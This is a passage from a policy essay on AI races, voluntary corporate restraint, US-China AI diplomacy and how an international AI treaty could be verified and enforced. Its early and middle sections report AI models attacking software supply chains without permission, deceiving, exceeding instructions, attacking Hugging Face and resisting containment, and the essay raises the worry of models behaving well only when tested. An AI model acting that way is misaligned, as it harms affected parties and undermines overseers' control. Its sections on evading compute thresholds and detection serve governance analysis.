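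Current evidence doesn't settle which case is closest to the truth. In simulations in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models aren't always better behaved. An optimist can see this as a defect that testers caught and engineers can fix. A pessimist will worry that the same training methods will eventually produce systems that behave well only while someone is testing them. Good results on today's tests can't rule this out, because such a system would pass them too.

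The resources that safety requires matter as well as its difficulty. A method that took few resources and also made products more reliable would probably spread without a regime, since even a careless company would want it. If safety took months of extra work or a large share of a company's computing power, a developer that feared losing the race would have a strong reason to skip it.

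## Whether companies and states hold back without enforcement

Developers might do costly safety work voluntarily if they thought the danger was serious enough or expected their rivals to do the same. If every developer that mattered did so, states could do without penalties and perhaps without a treaty. Game theory helps explain when such restraint can last, and the theory can be compared with AI companies' record since 2024.

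### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Once a team has won, only its own precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

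A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If *n* teams take the same precautions, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

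More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A higher *μ* makes it less likely, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
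|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge about capabilities raises the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking chances. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

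Later work qualifies this result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that information about rivals can also make a race less intense. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or a state that wrongly believed it was behind may learn that it need not hurry. Information is more dangerous when it shows that rivals are close, and the leading American AI companies already know that they are nearly level.

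The model explains how teams can end up in a dangerous race that none of them wanted. But each team chooses only once and can't make an agreement with the others, so the model doesn't show whether an agreement would have to be enforced.

### When cheating pays and when it doesn't

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented.

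| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The payoffs below come from *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a race to superintelligence between the United States and its rivals.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
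|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a rule for how much one developer, A, must trust another, B, before holding back. A should hold back if that gives it the higher average payoff, where *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back yields 3*p* and racing yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always more, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back yields 10*p* and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

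Enforcement solves the prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs. If racing brings an expected penalty of more than 2, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so a penalty of 10 works if inspectors catch more than one violation in five. In the assurance game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that holds back. Each side needs only enough evidence that the other is holding back, which inspections could provide without penalties.

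Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two sides may hold back without an outside enforcer if they play repeatedly, because each can threaten to race in future if the other cheats. With the payoffs above, a cheat gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so restraint can last if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make the payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. But the threat works only if others soon notice the cheating and can still respond. Askell and colleagues also warn that development may be more like a single round if AI progress is very rapid. A developer that expected superintelligence to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

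Enforcement is necessary in a prisoner's dilemma if the sides play only once or if cheating stays hidden too long. In other situations, trust and information may be enough, but they can also fail. In an assurance game, for example, both sides will race if each expects the other to.

### Which game developers are playing

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states are in an assurance game, because a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home by whoever controlled the system. It concludes that imperfect verification would be enough and that fear of conflict could replace formal enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes in the same order but with smaller differences. They give mutual restraint a value of 5, racing alone 3 and holding back alone 0. If a mutual race were worth 1, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival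 at least 33 percent likely to do the same, rather than 11 percent.

These payoffs depend on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, mutual restraint is worth 0.5, and a state that raced alone would certainly win unless it caused a catastrophe. If the state thinks racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, it prefers mutual restraint when a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If it thinks the risk is 1 percent, a catastrophe would have to be more than 49 times as bad as victory is good. Two governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still disagree about its likelihood, so one may prefer mutual restraint while the other prefers to race alone.

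Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a fuller version with two states that either pause or race at a 15 percent risk. If both fear a loss of control enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less, they may be in an assurance game, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. In another case, a state with a comfortable lead pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.

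The paper cites polls and expert statements as signs that people see the danger as increasingly serious. This concern makes a mutual pause more plausible, but presidents and their advisers make the decision, and Trump calls the existential threat a hoax. Neither the United States nor China has announced a halt to its own frontier development for safety reasons, so states have almost no record of voluntary restraint.

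A leading state could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides would keep such a pact out of self-interest, without an enforcer. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, it works only when the leader is ahead by certain amounts. America's current chip controls offer China no such exchange.

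The closest model for companies is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, and they slow down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and greater weight on future profits both favour restraint.

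The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If a disaster would mainly harm other people, they could keep racing at a level of risk the public would never accept.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can then gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but their result differs because the teams in their 2013 model choose only once and can't respond to what a rival does next. Evaluators would help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe if they checked whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace, but publishing detailed scores that show who is slightly ahead could intensify the race.

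*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in such races. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away but increased the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference.

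The players responded more to each other. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. An unsafe choice in the game also endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Still, the results suggest that many people hold back if their rival does, which is how players behave in an assurance game.

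### Promises on paper

The most explicit voluntary promises date from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul; four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds.

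Compliance was uneven. In the 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published frameworks. Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential disasters. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, but an outside panel of experts assigned the grades.

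Some companies have since loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. One of its reasons was that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors continued.

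A company in an assurance game would also write a conditional policy like this, so these changes don't prove that any company wants to cheat. But they make each company's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful rival, so one reckless release could give the others a reason to relax theirs.

Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary rules work better when someone can punish violations. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. That regulator is national, so the comparison supports binding domestic law more directly than a treaty.

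### Withholding a release

Companies have been more willing to hold back finished models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explains that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. No law forced OpenAI to cancel the release, which it had planned for October.

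The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it first appears. According to Last Week in AI (2026), the company launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day and said that it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra. Another flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November. Releasing a deceptive model could also have lost OpenAI business customers, so the cautious choice may also have been the profitable one. Jackson gives OpenAI considerable credit but objects that a private company should not make such a decision.

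Critics have a weaker case when they cite the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released soon after calling for a slowdown. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out within hours of each other on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. These were cheaper versions of existing technology, not a major step up in capability, and Anthropic said it had tested Opus 5.5 for alignment more rigorously than any earlier model. Amodei had also warned that "progress will still seem fast" (quoted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng, 2026). So the releases didn't break a promise, though they showed how hard the two companies were still competing for customers.

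Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November was a more serious test. Epoch AI reported that the model had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and beaten the earlier trend. Two months after the calls for a slower pace, the publicly visible frontier was advancing faster than expected, although one release can't show whether a company is developing AI more slowly than it otherwise would.

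The Chinese company Moonshot also showed restraint when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot accepted this loss of performance in a model whose weights it later published. However, the public still received a far more capable hacking tool than the previous model, which had scored 33 percent.

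On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, and they left their methods and the names of the affected algorithms out of their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). This is a good example of rivals holding back together, but both companies rely on secure networks, and neither would lose many customers by keeping the details secret. It is less clear that they would show the same restraint over a profitable capability.

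### Slowing development

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one, but OpenAI has sometimes paused development as well. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Jackson refers to more than one recent decision to pause. ABC News reports that Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and denied that it was locked in a race that prevented this.

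These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company can slow development without anyone forcing it to. But a two-week pause to fix a specific failure is a much smaller sacrifice than months of slower progress while rivals catch up. Outsiders also hear about pauses mainly from the company itself, and they can't easily tell whether it sped up other work.

Spending plans suggest that neither company expects to slow down for long. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $13.7 billion deal for computing power on the day Amodei published his essay. Citing The Information, it adds that Anthropic had committed to $517 billion of such purchases in the 11 months to August. OpenAI raised the amount it plans to spend on computing power by 2030 from about $600 billion to $750 billion. The contracts require a company to pay even if it decides to train more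 slowly. They don't prove that the companies will race, because the companies could use the capacity to serve customers or do safety research.

OpenAI seems to apply a stricter standard to release than to development. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted development to be safe too, but emphasized its very high bar for models it ships to users, according to another Chinese financial site, CFi.CN (2026). But models in internal use can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

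By November, this gap worried many of the companies' staff. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

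Companies that release less but develop just as fast may even make mutual restraint harder, because rivals would see fewer of each other's advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating becomes more attractive the longer it takes others to see a new capability. Employees' fears suggest that voluntary restraint has limited who can use the strongest systems much more than whether companies build them. Those fears don't prove that a company will behave recklessly, since fear can also lead it to stop.

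### Competition law

Companies that agreed to slow down together would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay better products resembles the agreements to limit output that the law exists to prevent, and a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court held that competitors could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

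Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is bad for companies but mostly good for their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a price war when they called for a slowdown, so a broad agreement to release fewer models could have protected their profits as well as the public. Askell and colleagues also argue that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research and products. This works for shared testing methods and incident reports, which take little away from customers. It is much harder to do with a limit on how fast models improve, because that is one of the main things the companies compete on.

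Each company can still act alone. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company could publish its own limits, let in outside evaluators and announce that it will slow down if others do. In an assurance game, such steps might build enough trust to start a wider slowdown. But if rivals discuss the terms privately, a court may treat their matching announcements as an agreement.

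An exemption would make cooperation legal but wouldn't require anyone to join. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman says that safety work such as monitoring has "significant costs" but is worth them, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. If Meta kept its usual pace, companies that slowed down could lose customers and researchers to it.

A national law limiting the speed of AI development could solve both problems for American companies, since they could comply without an agreement with their rivals, and the law would bind Meta too. Competition law is therefore a strong argument for government involvement but a weak one for a global treaty. A treaty would be necessary for this purpose only if the US government would not impose the limit without assurance that China was doing the same.

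## Whether a regime could be agreed, checked and enforced

An American limit on AI that depended on Chinese restraint would require an agreement with China and a way to verify compliance. If either proved impossible, a regime could still be necessary, but governments would have to put more effort into domestic limits, defences and making a regime possible later.

A regime would work only if states agreed to it, could check that others complied, and could penalize violations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of agreement is 30 percent and the chance of each of the other two is 60 percent. The chance of achieving all three is then about 11 percent. But states are more willing to sign what they can check, so better inspection methods could make agreement more likely too. If they raised the chance of verification to 90 percent and of agreement to 50 percent, the overall chance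 would be 27 percent. Work on verification may therefore be worthwhile even while the politics looks hopeless.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. They discussed it again at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account of that meeting, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump favoured closer cooperation. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

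The two governments then said in nearly identical sentences, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that they would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next session by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

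Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first that humans take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, and then that no "major military operation" begins without a human. The second version would allow machines to begin smaller attacks on their own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

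The Chinese account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi proposed that the two countries work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

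An incident channel could be valuable if a rogue system spread from one country to the other, since each government might otherwise mistake it for an attack. A rule about military decisions could make an accidental war less likely. But neither includes inspections, and neither would stop a company from training a system it could not control.

China says it wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" at a briefing on 31 July, as China Daily (2026) reports. He also said that too much regulation stifles innovation but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's dangers. In November he told the Security Council that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in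 responsible manner* (2026).

These statements support negotiating at the UN, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting oversight. In them, Fu does not offer to let anyone inspect a Chinese data centre. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been more specific and wants a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent overseers, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

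China has also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Fu describes its work as training, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications. Poorer countries may benefit a good deal from this work, but it isn't arms control. China's complaint about technological barriers is probably the most useful sign for a negotiator, because it identifies something Beijing wants and Washington could offer.

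### Whether a pact between two countries would do

A pact between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier development at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so the pact could start with only those two members. It would not last that way, because both countries would see others approaching the limit they had accepted. Finke thinks a state might then try to leave even a treaty with no exit clause. International law allows withdrawal after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one.

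James Baker suggests that a small group open its agreement to every state from the start and promise to work towards a global one. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise in a 1990 accord on chemical weapons, three years before the worldwide convention opened for signature. To attract countries with little AI industry, Baker would copy the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that accepted the restrictions would gain access to the most advanced systems and help using them.

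Members could also put pressure on countries outside the agreement by restricting their access to chips and trade. This would work much better if China were a member, because Chinese suppliers are almost the only alternative for a country that a Western coalition shuts out.

Governments may still hesitate to go first, because early members give something up while others wait. Treaties often address this by taking effect only once enough states have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once states hosting 90 percent of the world's advanced chips had ratified it, so that no state would be bound while most of its competitors remained free.

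A demanding condition for a treaty to take effect gives the last country needed great bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which secured European support for joining the World Trade Organization before ratifying. A condition based on chips would give both the United States and China a veto. That may be unavoidable, since a limit on AI would have little appeal to either country if it did not bind the other.

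Sceptics also object that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, answers that negotiators need a shared goal but rarely know the details in advance. Countries that agree on a trade deal in principle, for example, still have to discover which industries each insists on protecting. Governments called for a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing what it should achieve, and Manheim considers the result a jumble with no real commitments. Nuclear powers did agree that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they negotiated treaties that each dealt with part of the problem.

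This is a good reason to start talking before every rule is ready, but one of Manheim's examples shows its limits. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed ending nuclear weapons, disagreed about how to do it, and went more than two decades without a treaty against their spread. Today's governments probably don't share the goal either. Both leaders can support "human control" because the phrase does not specify whether anyone has to stop. An agreement that nobody may build superintelligence until it is safe would be a goal in Manheim's sense, but neither government has endorsed one.

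### Counting chips and finding data centres

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For frontier AI, it would involve counting advanced chips, registering the data centres that hold them, inspecting those sites and checking what the chips compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that much of the ideal technology doesn't exist yet, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) expects the difficulties to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that states prepare by developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and by setting up a partial system early.

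Counting chips could rely on a register that tracks each one from the factory, with random audits, as in Belfield's proposal. This needs little new technology. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,600 of them, or 0.16 percent. If inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9984<sup>*n*</sup>. Checking about 1,900 chips gives a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion.

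Checking a sample of registered chips would not detect chips that were never registered. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Governments would have to reconstruct past sales to trace such chips, and they would need inspectors in Chinese factories to monitor China's growing domestic production.

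Large data centres are easier to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. A site like that has its own substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and Epoch AI already estimates the size of the largest ones from images and building permits. Even the fastest builders have taken about four months to complete a frontier site, so analysts have several chances to notice one. But 1,600 H100s need only about 2.2 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing.

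### Seeing what the chips compute

Inspectors who enter a data centre can check serial numbers against the register, seal equipment and examine the cables. The cables matter because training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. If inspectors allow fast connections only within small groups of chips, the chips can still answer users' questions but are poor at training a large new model. States could do all this with existing technology if they were willing to admit inspectors.

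An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn trade secrets or how the armed forces use AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this tension between transparency and security among the main obstacles to an agreement. Governments could reduce it by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may examine and by using instruments that report only whether a site complies. But the host would then worry that the instruments were secretly collecting other information, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with them.

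Checking the computation itself is the least developed part. Yonadav Shavit set out one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is processing, which identifies them without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain them.
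4. They repeat parts of the recorded training on hardware that both sides trust, and check that the results match.

A developer that hid a training run would be unable to account for some of the fingerprints in its chips' records. The method works only if nobody can alter those records, and checking them is harder because repeated calculations on AI chips can differ slightly even when everyone is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chip, two on monitoring devices attached to it, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat every approach in use, so combining several would help, but many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said the tools for a coordinated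 slowdown were still missing.

Changes in training have also made checking harder. Developers now improve models by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, so from outside, training can look like a model serving customers. An agency that let companies keep using their existing models would have to distinguish that use from training.

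*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to reduce this burden by building AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a designated treaty. Other states could then examine how an agent works instead of watching everything it does. This might suit the understanding that Bessent described, since a military agent could refuse to start a major operation without human approval. But each side would have to be sure the agent in use was the one it had examined, and an army can replace software very quickly. The article also doesn't cover agents deployed by private companies. Finally, the proposal needs AI that reliably follows rules, which a safety treaty can't take for granted.

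### How better methods erode a compute threshold

A fixed limit on computation would lose its effect over time, even if computation could be measured perfectly, because better algorithms need less of it to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months). If the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> of the original computation to reach the same performance. The table applies this formula.

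| Halving time | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 19% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 17 months |
| 8 months | 35% | 13% | 0.6% | 27 months |
| 14 months | 55% | 30% | 5% | 47 months |

Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be dangerous today, and states set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> to be safe. On the central estimate, a developer could build an equally dangerous model within the limit after 27 months. To keep the same margin, states would have to lower the limit by about 65 percent every year, and each reduction would restrict companies that had been complying.

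The projection may be too pessimistic about a regime that works, because researchers found these improvements while they could run experiments on ever more chips, and a limit on training would slow further improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that much of the gain appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, a hidden project with few chips would benefit less than the table suggests. But the measurements leave out most gains developers make after initial training, and AI that automates research could speed up progress.

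Training a model across many sites weakens a limit on cluster size. In ordinary training, chips combine their results after every small step, which requires very fast connections. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, has each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. In tests with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training with about 1/500 of the communication. A year later, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across five countries on a trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for this model.

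That is small by frontier standards, but the same approach could be used with the unregistered clusters of 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows. One such cluster would need two years to reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Twenty of them, costing about $10 million, could reach it in five weeks if they lost no speed by working together, or ten weeks if they lost half. With 100 clusters, costing $50 million, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 10 to 20 weeks.

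Training a model across small clusters has practical obstacles. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, and standard methods would limit a site with 16 H100s to roughly 80 billion parameters. The developer would also have to buy 1,600 chips without attracting attention. Still, a regime can't rely on a compute threshold alone. It also needs an accurate count of chips, including those in small clusters, and probably some knowledge of what researchers are doing.

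### How soon a secret project would come to light

No state has yet been bound by an AI treaty, so estimates of how long a secret project would stay hidden depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose satellites, spies and insiders each have an independent 5 percent chance per month of exposing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 14 percent a month. Exposure is then more likely than not within five months and 84 percent likely within a year. If each chance is only 2 percent, exposure becomes more likely than not only after almost a year.

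We have to compare those times with the length of the project. If building a site takes four months and training a model takes three, the project has a 34 percent chance of finishing unnoticed in the first case and a 65 percent chance in the second. Inspectors would therefore gain a lot from catching early preparations, such as diverting chips or hiring specialists. The assumption of independence is also generous, because a government that passed a site off as a steelworks would fool satellite analysts and perhaps spies with the same story.

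Projects with more staff are also more likely to leak. If each employee has a 1 in 500 chance each year of telling a foreign government or an inspector, a project with 500 people has a 63 percent chance of a leak in a year, while one with 50 people has about a 10 percent chance. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and kept its purpose from the public, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it well before the first test. An AI project needs fewer people, and will need fewer still if AI does more of the work. Verification therefore looks most likely to detect a large national project that tries to reach the frontier quickly, and least likely to detect a small one that waits for better methods.

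### Penalties without force

Once a violation is detected, the penalty has to hurt the violator before it finishes its project. Cutting off its chip supply is quick and requires only the few countries that supply chips to act. This stops a project from growing but leaves it the chips it already has, so it works best early and against a state that has to import them. China is becoming less dependent on imported chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them as they develop their own. He also thought Chinese companies were probably many years behind, in which case the threat of a cutoff could still deter China for now.

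If the treaty is to restrain the United States too, China should be able to make a similar threat. China doesn't supply America's AI chips, but in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs. ABC News reports that Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments at the September summit. Each country can therefore hurt the other's industry, although a cut in rare earths would damage many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

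Finke expects that a breach would otherwise lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, as under most treaties. The Council can require every UN member to impose sanctions. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so it could act against a smaller state but hardly against the United States or China, the two that matter most. Countries could impose sanctions without the Council, but these usually take months or years to have much effect. Finke concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a state that expects advanced AI to free it from depending on others has less reason to protect its reputation, and such a state is also the most tempted to cheat.

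A more direct method would let treaty members stop each other's computing. Finke describes a scheme in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Belfield suggests self-disabling chips, which could let such a penalty take effect in days without a war.

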